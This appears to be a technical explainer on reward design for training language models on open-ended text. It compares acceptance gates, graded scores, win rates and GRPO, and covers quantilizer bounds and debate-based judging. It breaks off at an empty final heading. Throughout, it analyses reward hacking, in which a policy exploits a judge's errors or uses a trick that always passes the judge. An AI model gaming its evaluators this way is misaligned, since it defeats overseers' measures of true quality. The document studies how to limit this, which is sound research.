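# Graded comparative rewards and pass/fail acceptance gates in training language models on open-ended outputs

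## What is the difference between a gate and a graded reward?

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large amount of text. Developers then train it further on its own outputs. The model answers a prompt several times, the answers are rated, and developers update the model's parameters to make the better-rated answers more likely. The model being trained is usually called the policy.

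A program can rate some outputs, for example by comparing the last line of a mathematical solution with a reference answer or by running code against tests. Open-ended writing has no such verifier, and according to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models optimised without one tend towards fluent but poor text. An explanation or a recommendation rarely has a single right answer, as Ye, Dong and colleagues point out in *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026), and its quality depends on several things, such as factuality, completeness, organisation and style. Training on such tasks therefore relies on a judge, which may be a human expert but is often another language model. The judge's verdict is a proxy for true quality, meaning whatever the developer wants to improve. Researchers measure true quality with ground-truth labels, or with a stronger evaluator that they keep out of training. Reward hacking occurs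 when the policy gains reward by exploiting the judge's errors while true quality stalls or falls.

Suppose the policy writes eight drafts of a report for one prompt, and the judge scores them 9, 8, 7, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2. With an acceptance gate, the developer sets a pass mark, say 7, trains the policy to imitate the four drafts that reach it, and discards the other four. With a graded reward, all eight scores go to a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which makes the high-scoring drafts more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

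Choosing between a gate and a graded reward involves two separate decisions. The first is the form of the signal, which can be a pass or fail, a grade, or a comparison with other drafts. The second is whether the model only learns to imitate the drafts that are kept or also learns to make the rejected ones less likely. A developer can make either decision without the other.

### What the judge reads

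In the simplest set-up, the judge reads the prompt and the draft, perhaps with a list of criteria, and gives its verdict. The judge can miss flaws that are too subtle for it to find without help.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent won. The game is zero-sum, and each agent trains to maximise its own probability of winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bali. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge now has two relevant facts that neither answer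 contained.

The debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. They also note that the trained agent can answer without a debate, because the debate's purpose was to supply the reward during training.

More recent experiments often use an asymmetric version of debate, in which one model proposes an answer and a second, the critic, assesses it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree or disagree with the answer. In their simplest baseline, the judge sees only the problem and the answer, so debate adds the critic's stance and arguments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead reward the critic for defeating the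 solution. The judge reads the question, the visible solution and a critique of at most 150 words, but not either side's private reasoning.

Both groups worked on tasks with known answers (programming and grid puzzles in one case, competition-style mathematics in the other), and Elasky and colleagues describe transfer to fuzzier tasks as a hypothesis. The role of debate in the design does carry over to such tasks. Debate changes the judge's input but doesn't determine how the verdict is used. Elasky and colleagues ask the judge to label the answer correct or incorrect, as a gate requires. Kenton and colleagues collect eight independent votes and reward the proposer with its share of them. If six of the eight votes favor the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

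### The form of the signal

Each of those eight votes is a yes or a no, but their average is a grade. Checklists work the same way. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that requires the answer to have three bullet points, mention Paris, and avoid the word "travel". A response that meets only two of these requirements gets 0 from a strict pass/fail verdict and 2/3 from a checklist that averages the items. For open-ended tasks, the items often carry weights. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the judge returns true or false on each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the satisfied criteria divided by the sum of all positive weights.

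A pass mark converts a graded score into a pass/fail signal. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method, VDS-TTT, that trains on a candidate answer only when a verifier's score for it exceeds a threshold. The developer therefore decides whether a signal is pass/fail or graded, and may use the same judge for either. Two rates describe a judge used as a gate. The false-accept rate is the share of bad outputs it accepts, and the true-accept rate is the share of good outputs it accepts.

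A comparative signal depends on how a draft compares with other drafts. The simplest method is best-of-n, which samples n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. If the top draft of eight scores 9, best-of-8 keeps only that draft. It would also keep one draft if all eight were very bad, whereas a gate would reject them all.

Win rate depends on the full ranking of the drafts. Each draft is compared with the other seven, and a tie counts as half a win. The draft that scored 9 wins every comparison and gets 1. The draft that scored 8 wins six of seven and gets 0.857. The two drafts that scored 7 each beat four others and tie with each other, so each gets 4.5/7, or 0.643. The remaining four get 0.429, 0.286, 0.143 and 0.

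*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used win rates of this kind as one reward for training a model to write long research reports. With eight drafts, this takes 28 comparisons per prompt. The paper proposes a repeated tournament in which the judge picks winners from small groups, the winners collect points and advance, and the point totals become the reward. A knockout in pairs takes seven comparisons per tournament. The judge in such a design reads drafts side by side and does not have to score them. The win rates above come from the eight scores only so that every design can use the same drafts.

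### What the learner does with it

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses a gate to choose which responses the model learns to imitate. Later work cites the version in *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), which samples K responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model (a network that predicts human preferences), keeps the best one, fine-tunes the policy on the kept responses, and repeats with the improved policy. The paper's language experiments were on open-ended dialogue, which has no answer key.

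In its original form, RAFT is best-of-n followed by imitation. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) equate it with rejection-sampling fine-tuning and run it on mathematics with a pass/fail reward, keeping every response that passes. They point to STaR, a 2022 method that also trained a model on its own reasoning, as an earlier version of the idea. In all these versions, the fine-tuning step maximises the sum of $\log \pi(a \mid x)$ over the kept outputs, where $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives to output $a$ for prompt $x$, so every kept output has weight one and every discarded output has weight zero.

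Policy-gradient methods multiply each draft's contribution to the update by a number that can be negative. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the number is the draft's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of draft $i$ in a group of $n$ drafts for the same prompt, and every token in a draft receives the same advantage. The eight drafts have a mean reward of 5.625 and a standard deviation of 2.34. The top draft is 3.375 above the mean, which gives it an advantage of +1.44, and the bottom draft is 3.625 below it, which gives it an advantage of −1.55. The usual implementation also subtracts a penalty for KL divergence, which measures, here in nats, how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting one.

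The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that this advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with the others in its group. *EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical question answering, treats the group mean as the boundary between positive and negative examples because the update reverses direction there. GRPO therefore makes a scalar reward, one number given to each output on its own, relative. Unlike a win rate, the result still depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

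If GRPO receives the gate's verdicts instead of the scores, four drafts have reward 1 and four have reward 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail. In general, if a share $p$ of the group passes, each pass gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each fail gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) tabulates these values for groups of eight. If the pass mark rises to 9, only one draft passes. It gets +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38.

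Given the same four passing and four failing drafts, imitation trains only on the passes. The rejected drafts may still lose some probability, but only as a side effect, because probabilities sum to one and the kept drafts are gaining. GRPO's update penalises the rejected drafts directly. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) analyses the two halves of a right/wrong reward separately. Reinforcing correct samples resembles ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Penalising an incorrect sample lowers the probability of its tokens and spreads what they lose over the alternatives, in proportion to the probability the policy already gave them. The two methods also differ when all eight drafts pass, because imitation trains on all eight while every GRPO advantage is zero. "Reinforcement learning with a binary reward" and "rejection sampling"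 are therefore different designs, even when they share a judge and a pass mark.

An experiment can easily change both the reward function and the algorithm, then credit the result to one of them. *DeepSeekMath* treats the two as separate components of any training method, but its comparison of rejection-sampling fine-tuning with GRPO changes both. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning used a rule to check the final answer, while GRPO used a reward model's score. GRPO performed better, which the paper attributes to the way it varies the strength of reinforcement and penalty. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the finer signal. Xiong and colleagues ran a cleaner test by keeping the pass/fail reward fixed while changing the algorithm, and found a surprisingly small gap on mathematics.

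In one less familiar pairing, Zeng and colleagues gave a policy graded rewards but in some runs trained it only on the above-average answers. A more common pairing for open-ended work appears in the baseline of Ye and colleagues, which uses a judge's rating from 1 to 10 directly as the reward in GRPO.

### When one score is wrong

The table compares the designs. The last column shows the graded reward recalculated after a judge error raises the top draft's score from 9 to 30.

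| Score | Gate at 7, imitation (weight) | Best-of-8, imitation (weight) | Gate at 7, GRPO (advantage) | Scores, GRPO (advantage) | Win rate | Scores, GRPO, after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | +1.00 | +1.44 | 1 | +2.57 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | +1.00 | +1.01 | 0.857 | −0.03 |
| 7 (two drafts) | 1 | 0 | +1.00 | +0.59 | 0.643 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.27 | 0.429 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.69 | 0.286 | −0.50 |
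| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.12 | 0.143 | −0.62 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.55 | 0 | −0.74 |

A reward model with no upper limit on its output can mistakenly score a draft 30 instead of 9, which a judge confined to a scale of 1 to 10 cannot do. The mistake doesn't affect the gate, since both scores are above the pass mark of 7. It doesn't affect best-of-8 or the win rates either, because the order of the drafts stays the same. Dong and colleagues likewise note that RAFT depends less on the scale of the reward because it filters by rank.

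With the graded reward, the group mean rises from 5.625 to 8.25, so the draft that scored 8 is now below average. Training slightly discourages that draft instead of reinforcing it, and discourages the worst draft half as strongly as before. Dividing by the standard deviation limits the effect. However large the error grows, the top advantage in a group of eight cannot exceed the square root of 7, about 2.65, and the other seven advantages all approach −0.38. A gate produces these same values when one draft in eight passes, so a large enough scoring error makes the graded reward act like a gate that only the misscored draft passes.

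This error did less harm than it could have because it fell on the draft that deserved to win anyway. Suppose it had raised the 2 to 30 instead. The gate would then accept the worst draft along with the four good ones. Best-of-8 would keep only the worst draft, and its win rate would be 1. Under the graded reward, the mean would rise to 9.125, so even the draft that scored 9 would fall below average, and training would reinforce only the worst draft.

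A small scoring error near the pass mark can also distort the gate more than the graded reward. If the judge gives a 7 to the draft that should score 5, that draft's advantage rises from −0.27 to +0.48 under graded scores, and from −1.00 to +0.77 under the gate. If the model is instead trained to imitate the drafts that pass, this draft, which should have been discarded, gets the same weight as the best of the eight.

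## What does each design train the model towards?

The table above shows the weights and advantages for one update on one group of eight drafts. Over many updates, each design pushes the policy towards its own target distribution over outputs. The derivations of these targets below assume that the model can represent any distribution and has enough samples to learn it. They use only the judge's scores, so they hold for essays as well as for mathematics. In them, $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting policy gives to output $y$ on a fixed prompt.

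### Imitating what the gate accepts

Suppose a share $p$ of the starting policy's outputs pass the gate. Each accepted output is then a draw from the starting distribution conditioned on acceptance:

$$\pi_{\text{gate}}(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{p} \ \text{ if } y \text{ passes, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

With enough samples, the distribution that maximizes the average log-probability of the accepted outputs is $\pi_{\text{gate}}$, the distribution that generated them. Training that reaches this maximum makes every accepted output $1/p$ times as likely as before, so accepted outputs keep their relative probabilities. If accepted reports scoring 7 were three times as common as those scoring 9 before training, they still are afterwards.

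The KL divergence is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of new probability to old. Here that ratio is always $1/p$, so the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$. A gate that accepts one output in ten gives a divergence of 2.30 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves both results for a sampler that draws until an output reaches a threshold, which takes $1/p$ draws on average. It also gives the sampler's win rate against the starting policy, $1 - p/2$. An accepted output beats every output that fails the gate and, on average, half of those that pass. At $p = 0.1$, the sampler wins 95% of comparisons.

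In practice, training on accepted outputs narrows the policy more than exact conditioning would. Xiong and colleagues found that training only on correct mathematical answers quickly reduced the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. This method learned faster than GRPO at first, but GRPO later overtook it. Exact conditioning would stop reducing variety once every output passed. Training on samples probably keeps reducing it because four answers per prompt miss most of the acceptable ones, and the policy gradually loses those that the samples miss. An essay prompt has far more acceptable answers than a math problem, so the samples would miss more of them.

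### Keeping the best of n

For best-of-n, only the ranking matters. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the starting policy's outputs that score no higher than $y$. If scores never tie, a random output is equally likely to fall at any quantile between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ outputs falls below quantile $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. The density is the derivative, $n u^{n-1}$, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output by

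$$n\,F(y)^{\,n-1}.$$

With $n = 10$, the very best output becomes ten times as likely, an output at the 90th percentile 3.9 times as likely, and a median output about a fiftieth as likely. The probability that the kept output comes from the top tenth is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. With a gate that accepts only the top tenth, it would be 100%.

The KL divergence is again an average log-ratio. It equals $\ln n$ plus $(n-1)$ times the average of $\ln u$ for the kept outputs. That average is $-1/n$, which gives

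$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the base policy, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, gives 1.40 nats for $n = 10$. Researchers had long quoted the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, the base policy has two equally likely outputs, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1. As $n$ grows, best-of-$n$ approaches always choosing the better output, so its KL divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

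Long essays almost never repeat word for word, so for them the formula for best-of-n's KL divergence fails mainly when the judge's scores are coarse. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that used best-of-n as a low-compute substitute for debate training, faced this problem. If it had sampled five yes/no verdicts per answer, many answers could have tied at five out of five, so it used the judge's probability of a "yes", which gives a continuous score. With a pass/fail score and one output in ten passing, best-of-10 selects a passing output 65% of the time. Its KL divergence from the original model is only 0.89 nats because it picks at random among ties.

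### Maximising a reward with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_0).$$

Both terms are averages over the policy's outputs, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, gives one:

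$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi^*).$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The objective therefore has a single maximum, at $\pi^*$. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same identity, on the condition that $Z$ is finite.

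If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, every passing output gets the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ and every failing one gets 1, so the odds of passing rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.2$ that factor is 148. If 10% of outputs passed at the start, the odds go from 1:9 to about 16.5:1, and 94% pass after training, with a KL divergence of 1.96 nats from the starting model. The passing outputs keep their relative probabilities, as they do under imitation. As $\beta$ shrinks, the target approaches the one for imitating the passing outputs. A pass/fail signal therefore trains the model towards almost the same distribution whether the developer uses imitation on the passing outputs or reinforcement learning on the verdicts.

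That equivalence depends on a network that can represent the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts qualitatively that when the network cannot, a small $\beta$ pushes it towards ever fewer accepted outputs. Suppose the network can represent two policies. One spreads over many good answers, passes 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of 2 nats from the reference model. The other always gives the same passing answer and has a KL divergence of 10 nats. Their objectives are $0.95 - 2\beta$ and $1 - 10\beta$, so the repeated answer scores higher when $\beta$ is below about 0.006. Repeating one long report word for word would bring the divergence far above 10 nats, so in open-ended work I expect collapse onto a template before collapse onto a single text. With no penalty at all, a policy that always gives one passing answer gets the same expected reward as one that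 spreads over thousands. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and argues that the expected-reward objective itself creates the pressure to collapse, while the KL penalty only opposes it.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a complication. When a share $p$ of the current policy's outputs pass, the advantage of a pass exceeds that of a fail by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 3.33 at $p = 0.1$. The same $\beta$ therefore allows a much larger shift than it would with raw 0/1 rewards. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out what happens if each round of GRPO reaches its optimum and the next round starts from there:

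$$\text{new odds of passing} = \text{starting odds} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right),$$

where $p$ is the pass rate after the previous round (the paper adds a small constant under the root to keep the expression finite). Any pass rate at which this recursion settles is higher than the starting one. From 10%, a penalty of $\beta = 2$ gives 37%, then 24%, and settles near 26%. A penalty of $\beta = 2/3$ gives 94%, then 98.6%, then more than 99.99%.

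Mroueh tested the theory on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using a half-billion-parameter model and $\beta = 0.1$. The average success rate on test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. At that $\beta$, the recursion would bring the success rate to nearly 100% on any problem where it was appreciable at the start. The run fell far short of this target, which he attributes to statistical and computational error. His analysis also leaves out clipping, which GRPO normally uses to limit the size of each update. Success rates barely changed on problems that the model never solved at the start, as the formula predicts. Every target in this section has the same limitation, because each one reweights outputs that the starting policy could already produce.

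### Scores and win rates

With a graded reward, each extra point multiplies an output's relative probability by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose one output in a million contains a string that leads a reward model to wrongly score it at 30, while every other output scores 7. At $\beta = 1$, the misscored output gains a factor of $e^{23}$, nearly ten billion, relative to the rest, and ends up with 99.99% of the probability. A gate that accepts one output in ten, or best-of-10 sampling, would raise its probability to at most one in 100,000.

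Capping the score helps less when $\beta$ is smaller. If the maximum score is 10, the misscored output gains a factor of $e^3$ at $\beta = 1$ and remains very rare. At $\beta = 0.2$, it gains a factor of $e^{15}$ and ends up with 77% of the probability.

A win rate against the starting policy removes the dependence on the scale. This design compares each output with fresh outputs from the starting policy instead of the other drafts in its group. Beirami and colleagues show that this win rate equals the output's score quantile, taken at the midpoint of any tie, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves every comparison, and therefore the target, unchanged. The drawback is that a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

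With the win rate as the reward, the target distribution multiplies the probability of an output at quantile $u$ by $e^{u/\beta}$ divided by a constant. For small $\beta$, the largest multiplier is close to $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target is almost the same as best-of-10. It puts 63% of its outputs in the top tenth of the reference model's distribution, and its KL divergence from that model is 1.30 nats.

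Beirami and colleagues also found that best-of-n is close to optimal, both in a toy model with three outputs and in the limit where every output is rare. In that limit, best-of-10 wins 90.91% of comparisons against the starting policy, and the best achievable at the same 1.40 nats is 90.95%. A gate needs 1.70 nats to match best-of-10, but it takes only 5.5 draws on average instead of ten, so the paper calls sampling until an output meets a threshold the more effective use of a fixed compute budget.

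The table compares the targets. It assumes that there are no ties in the underlying scores and that the pass/fail reward accepts the top tenth. The last row also assumes that the scores are normally distributed.

| Design | KL cost (nats) | Share in the top tenth | Win rate against the start | Largest multiplier on any output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate at the top tenth, imitation | 2.30 | 100% | 95% | 10 |
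| Best-of-10, imitation | 1.40 | 65% | 91% | 10 |
| Pass/fail reward, β = 0.2 | 1.96 | 94% | 92% | 9.4 |
| Win-rate reward, β = 0.1 | 1.30 | 63% | 90% | 10 |
| Graded score, β = half a standard deviation | 2.00 | 76% | 92% | no limit |

In the last row, the trained policy looks unremarkable on average, with a mean score two standard deviations higher than before training and a moderate KL divergence. The difference is in the tail, where the multiplier keeps growing with the score.

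### The quantilizer bound

The last column of the table matters because of an argument that predates this kind of language-model training. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to agents that maximise an imperfect goal. A quantilizer takes a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human might perform, ranks them by the goal, and picks at random from the top share $q$. If a gate accepts the top share $p$ of a policy's outputs and a model learns to imitate them perfectly, that model is a quantilizer with $q = p$.

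Let $c(y) \ge 0$ be the harm done by output $y$, including any harm that the judge fails to notice. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{gate}}[c] = \sum_{y \text{ passes}} \frac{\pi_0(y)}{p}\,c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

The inequality holds because adding the rejected outputs back in cannot decrease the sum. If the starting policy invents a source in one report out of a thousand, a gate with $p = 0.1$ raises that to at most one in a hundred, even if the judge accepts every report with an invented source. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the same figures, at most 10 times the expected cost for the top 10% of actions and at most 100 times for the top 1%.

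The bound needs only a cap on the multiplier, so it also holds for best-of-n, with $n$ in place of $1/p$. Taylor also shows that the quantilizer is the best choice for a given cap. For example, if no output may become more than ten times as likely, the highest expected score comes from making the top tenth ten times as likely and dropping everything else. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the theorem.

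The gate is optimal if closeness to the starting policy is measured by the largest ratio of new to old probability, and the exponential target is optimal if it is measured by the average log-ratio (the KL divergence). For rare and severe harms, limiting the largest ratio is safer, because the KL divergence can stay small even when a very rare output becomes far more likely.

The guarantee is only as good as the starting policy, so a cap of 10 gives no protection if the model already misleads readers in 15% of its essays. It also covers only harms that make an output worse than its explicit reward indicates. Carey splits true performance into the explicit reward and an unstated remainder, and shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the remainder has an upper limit. When the remainder has only a lower limit, the explicit reward may greatly undervalue some actions, and either plain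 imitation or full optimisation gives a better guarantee.

Carey also tested the idea on three small control tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a simulated robot hop, and playing video pinball. In each, a reinforcement-learning agent raised the explicit reward but did badly on the true reward, and the quantilizers did better on the true reward. The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. These tasks are very different from essay writing. The results support the claim that quantilizing is safer than maximising a bad proxy, but give weaker support to the claim that it improves on imitation.

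A related bound covers ordinary misjudgements, such as scoring a report somewhat too high. If the judge's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's outputs is $\varepsilon$, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average error on the outputs that a gate accepts is at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{p}$, or $3.2\varepsilon$ at $p = 0.1$. For best-of-10, the bound is $2.3\varepsilon$.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that some amplification of this kind is unavoidable. In the worst case, any selection method falls short of an ideal policy by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the average ratio of the ideal policy's probabilities to the starting policy's. If the ideal policy produces only the truly best 4% of outputs, $C$ is 25 and the shortfall is at least $1.25\,\varepsilon$.

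Best-of-n can reach the best possible guarantee if $n$ is well chosen and the ideal policy's largest probability ratio is limited, which is also the quantilizer's condition. Best-of-n gets worse once $n$ passes a critical value. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that penalises large probability ratios more heavily than KL divergence does, and prove that extra samples do not make it worse.

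### Why repeated rounds weaken the bound

If the judge is consistent and the pass mark doesn't change, a second round of gating has no effect, because every output of the perfectly trained policy already passes. The cap is still $1/p$.

Suppose a noisy judge accepts output $y$ with probability $a(y)$, independently each time. One round of training on accepted outputs multiplies the probability of $y$ by $a(y)$, up to a constant, and $k$ rounds multiply it by $a(y)^k$. Since $a(y)^k = e^{k \ln a(y)}$, the resulting distribution is the target of KL-penalised reinforcement learning with reward $\ln a(y)$ and penalty coefficient $\beta = 1/k$. Repeated noisy gating therefore maximises a graded reward, with a KL penalty that weakens every round.

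Suppose one report in a thousand uses a trick that always gets past the judge, while every other report passes half the time. After one round, the trick appears in 0.2% of reports. Each further round doubles its odds, and after ten rounds it appears in just over half of them. The single-round bound still holds for each round, but over $k$ rounds the bounds multiply. Judges of open-ended text are often inconsistent between readings, so this case is probably the normal one for such text.

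A rising pass mark has the same effect even with a perfectly consistent judge. If each round accepts the top tenth of the current policy's outputs, three rounds reach the top thousandth of the original ones. The cap on how much any output's probability can increase is then a factor of 1,000, and the KL divergence from the original policy is 6.9 nats. Imitating the best of eight outputs for five rounds is equivalent to a single round of best-of-32,768, because the numbers of draws multiply. The misscored one-in-a-million output from the earlier example would then have a probability of about 3%, and two more rounds would raise it to 88%.

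Restarting from the original weights does not prevent this. STaR restarts from them in every round, as Xiong and colleagues point out, but it still imitates answers from the latest policy. To keep the bound, the developer has to sample the outputs from the starting policy or keep the trained policy close to it in some other way.

A KL penalty is one way to keep the trained policy close to the starting policy. In Mroueh's recursion, each round reweights the original policy rather than the previous round's, so no output's probability can exceed $1/p$ times its starting value, where $p$ is the original pass rate. This bound assumes that the judge always gives the same output the same verdict.

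*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models a judge that makes mistakes and tracks the total share of bad outputs over many updates. Without a penalty, the share falls towards zero if the judge accepts good outputs more often than bad ones, and rises towards 100% if it accepts bad outputs more often. Any penalty, however small, makes the share settle between these extremes, though it can still settle close to 100% if the penalty is very small. The analysis has only two classes of output, so it cannot represent the trick in the example above, which can spread even when the judge rejects most bad outputs, because the judge accepts the trick more often than good work.

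## How much does the model learn from each judged output?

The targets in the previous section assume that the policy can learn from as many judged outputs as it needs. A real training run has a limited number of them, and each open-ended output takes a lot of work to judge, since the judge has to read a whole report and perhaps a debate about it. How much the policy learns from a fixed number of verdicts depends on how much information each verdict contains and how much of it the learning method uses.

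### What one verdict contains

A verdict carries more information when it was harder to predict. If a share $p$ of outputs pass the gate, a pass carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits and a fail carries $\log_2(1/(1-p))$ bits. The average verdict therefore carries

$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

This average is never more than one bit, and it reaches one bit only when half the outputs pass. The table splits it into the part from passes and the part from fails. The last column gives the chance that eight drafts for one prompt all get the same verdict, which matters for GRPO.

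| Share that passes | Bits per verdict | From passes | From fails | Chance that eight verdicts all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 92% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 66% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 43% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 43% |

At 10% acceptance, a pass carries 3.3 bits of information and a fail only 0.15, so passes supply most of the total even though they are rare. At 90% acceptance, fails supply most of it. Imitation trains only on the passes, so it discards little information while the policy is weak and more as the policy improves. GRPO gives the larger weight to whichever verdict is rarer.

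These figures measure information about the verdict, and a judge that makes mistakes gives less information about quality. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. If half the outputs are good, each verdict carries 0.40 bits about quality. If only one output in ten is good, 27% of outputs pass and each verdict carries 0.84 bits, but only 0.14 of those bits are about quality.

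Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts bits to explain why reinforcement learning needs so few trainable parameters. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In one mathematics run, the company trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 samples each. At one bit per sample, the run supplies about 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA had 3 million parameters and performed as well as training the full model. A judge that used ten grades equally often would supply 3.3 bits per sample, or about 1.06 million bits in total, still fewer than the LoRA's 3 million parameters. Supervised learning gets information from every token. Thinking Machines estimates that when each output has thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning absorbs about a thousand times less information per token than supervised learning does.

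Reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps, even though the reward carries so few bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author calls speculative, suggests that this is because every bit of reward concerns success at the task, while most of the bits in next-token prediction concern incidental wording. The same argument implies that reinforcement learning needs a capable starting model, because a few bits can make existing behaviour more reliable but cannot teach a language from scratch. The argument assumes that the reward is perfectly specified, but when a judge grades essays, some of the bits in its verdicts reflect its tastes and others are random.

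### Groups that teach nothing

When all eight drafts in a GRPO group pass, or all eight fail, the policy learns nothing from them. The chance of this is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, where $p$ is the pass rate, so it is 66% at a pass rate of 5%. At that rate, the developer needs about 24 judged drafts to get one group that changes the policy. Increasing the group size to 32 lowers the chance that all drafts get the same verdict to 19%, but requires more judge calls per prompt.

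An average pass rate can hide how many groups have uniform verdicts. If half the prompts always pass and the other half never do, the average is 50%, but every group is uniform. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in GRPO runs on arithmetic puzzles of mixed difficulty, the share of uniform groups rose from 26–29% in the first 25 steps to 61–70% in the last 25 of 300, so most of the verdicts by then had no effect on the policy. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, samples extra prompts and drops those with uniform verdicts. This fills each batch with useful groups, but it doesn't reduce the number of judge calls, because the judge has to rate the drafts before DAPO can check whether the verdicts agree.

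With imitation, the policy also learns nothing from a group in which every draft fails, and little from one in which every draft passes, since it already writes passing drafts for that prompt.

A developer can avoid uniform groups by choosing different problems or drawing more samples and, for essays, unlike in mathematics, by moving the pass mark. Setting it at the median score for each prompt gives four passes and four fails in every group of eight, provided no scores tie. However, a pass mark that rises as the policy improves weakens the quantilizer bound from the previous section.

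A graded reward avoids most uniform groups, because eight drafts rarely get identical scores. The advantage is greatest when passes are very rare. In one experiment, *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) trained a language model to put words into categories. An exact-match reward stayed at essentially zero for all 100,000 episodes, while the average reward for closeness in meaning rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. The rise shows that partial credit gave the policy something to learn from where exact matching gave it almost nothing, but it doesn't show how many answers became exactly right, because the two rewards use different scales. Adding a graded score to a verifier's pass/fail verdict has a similar effect, and a later section covers such combinations.

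### Finer grades and the judge's noise

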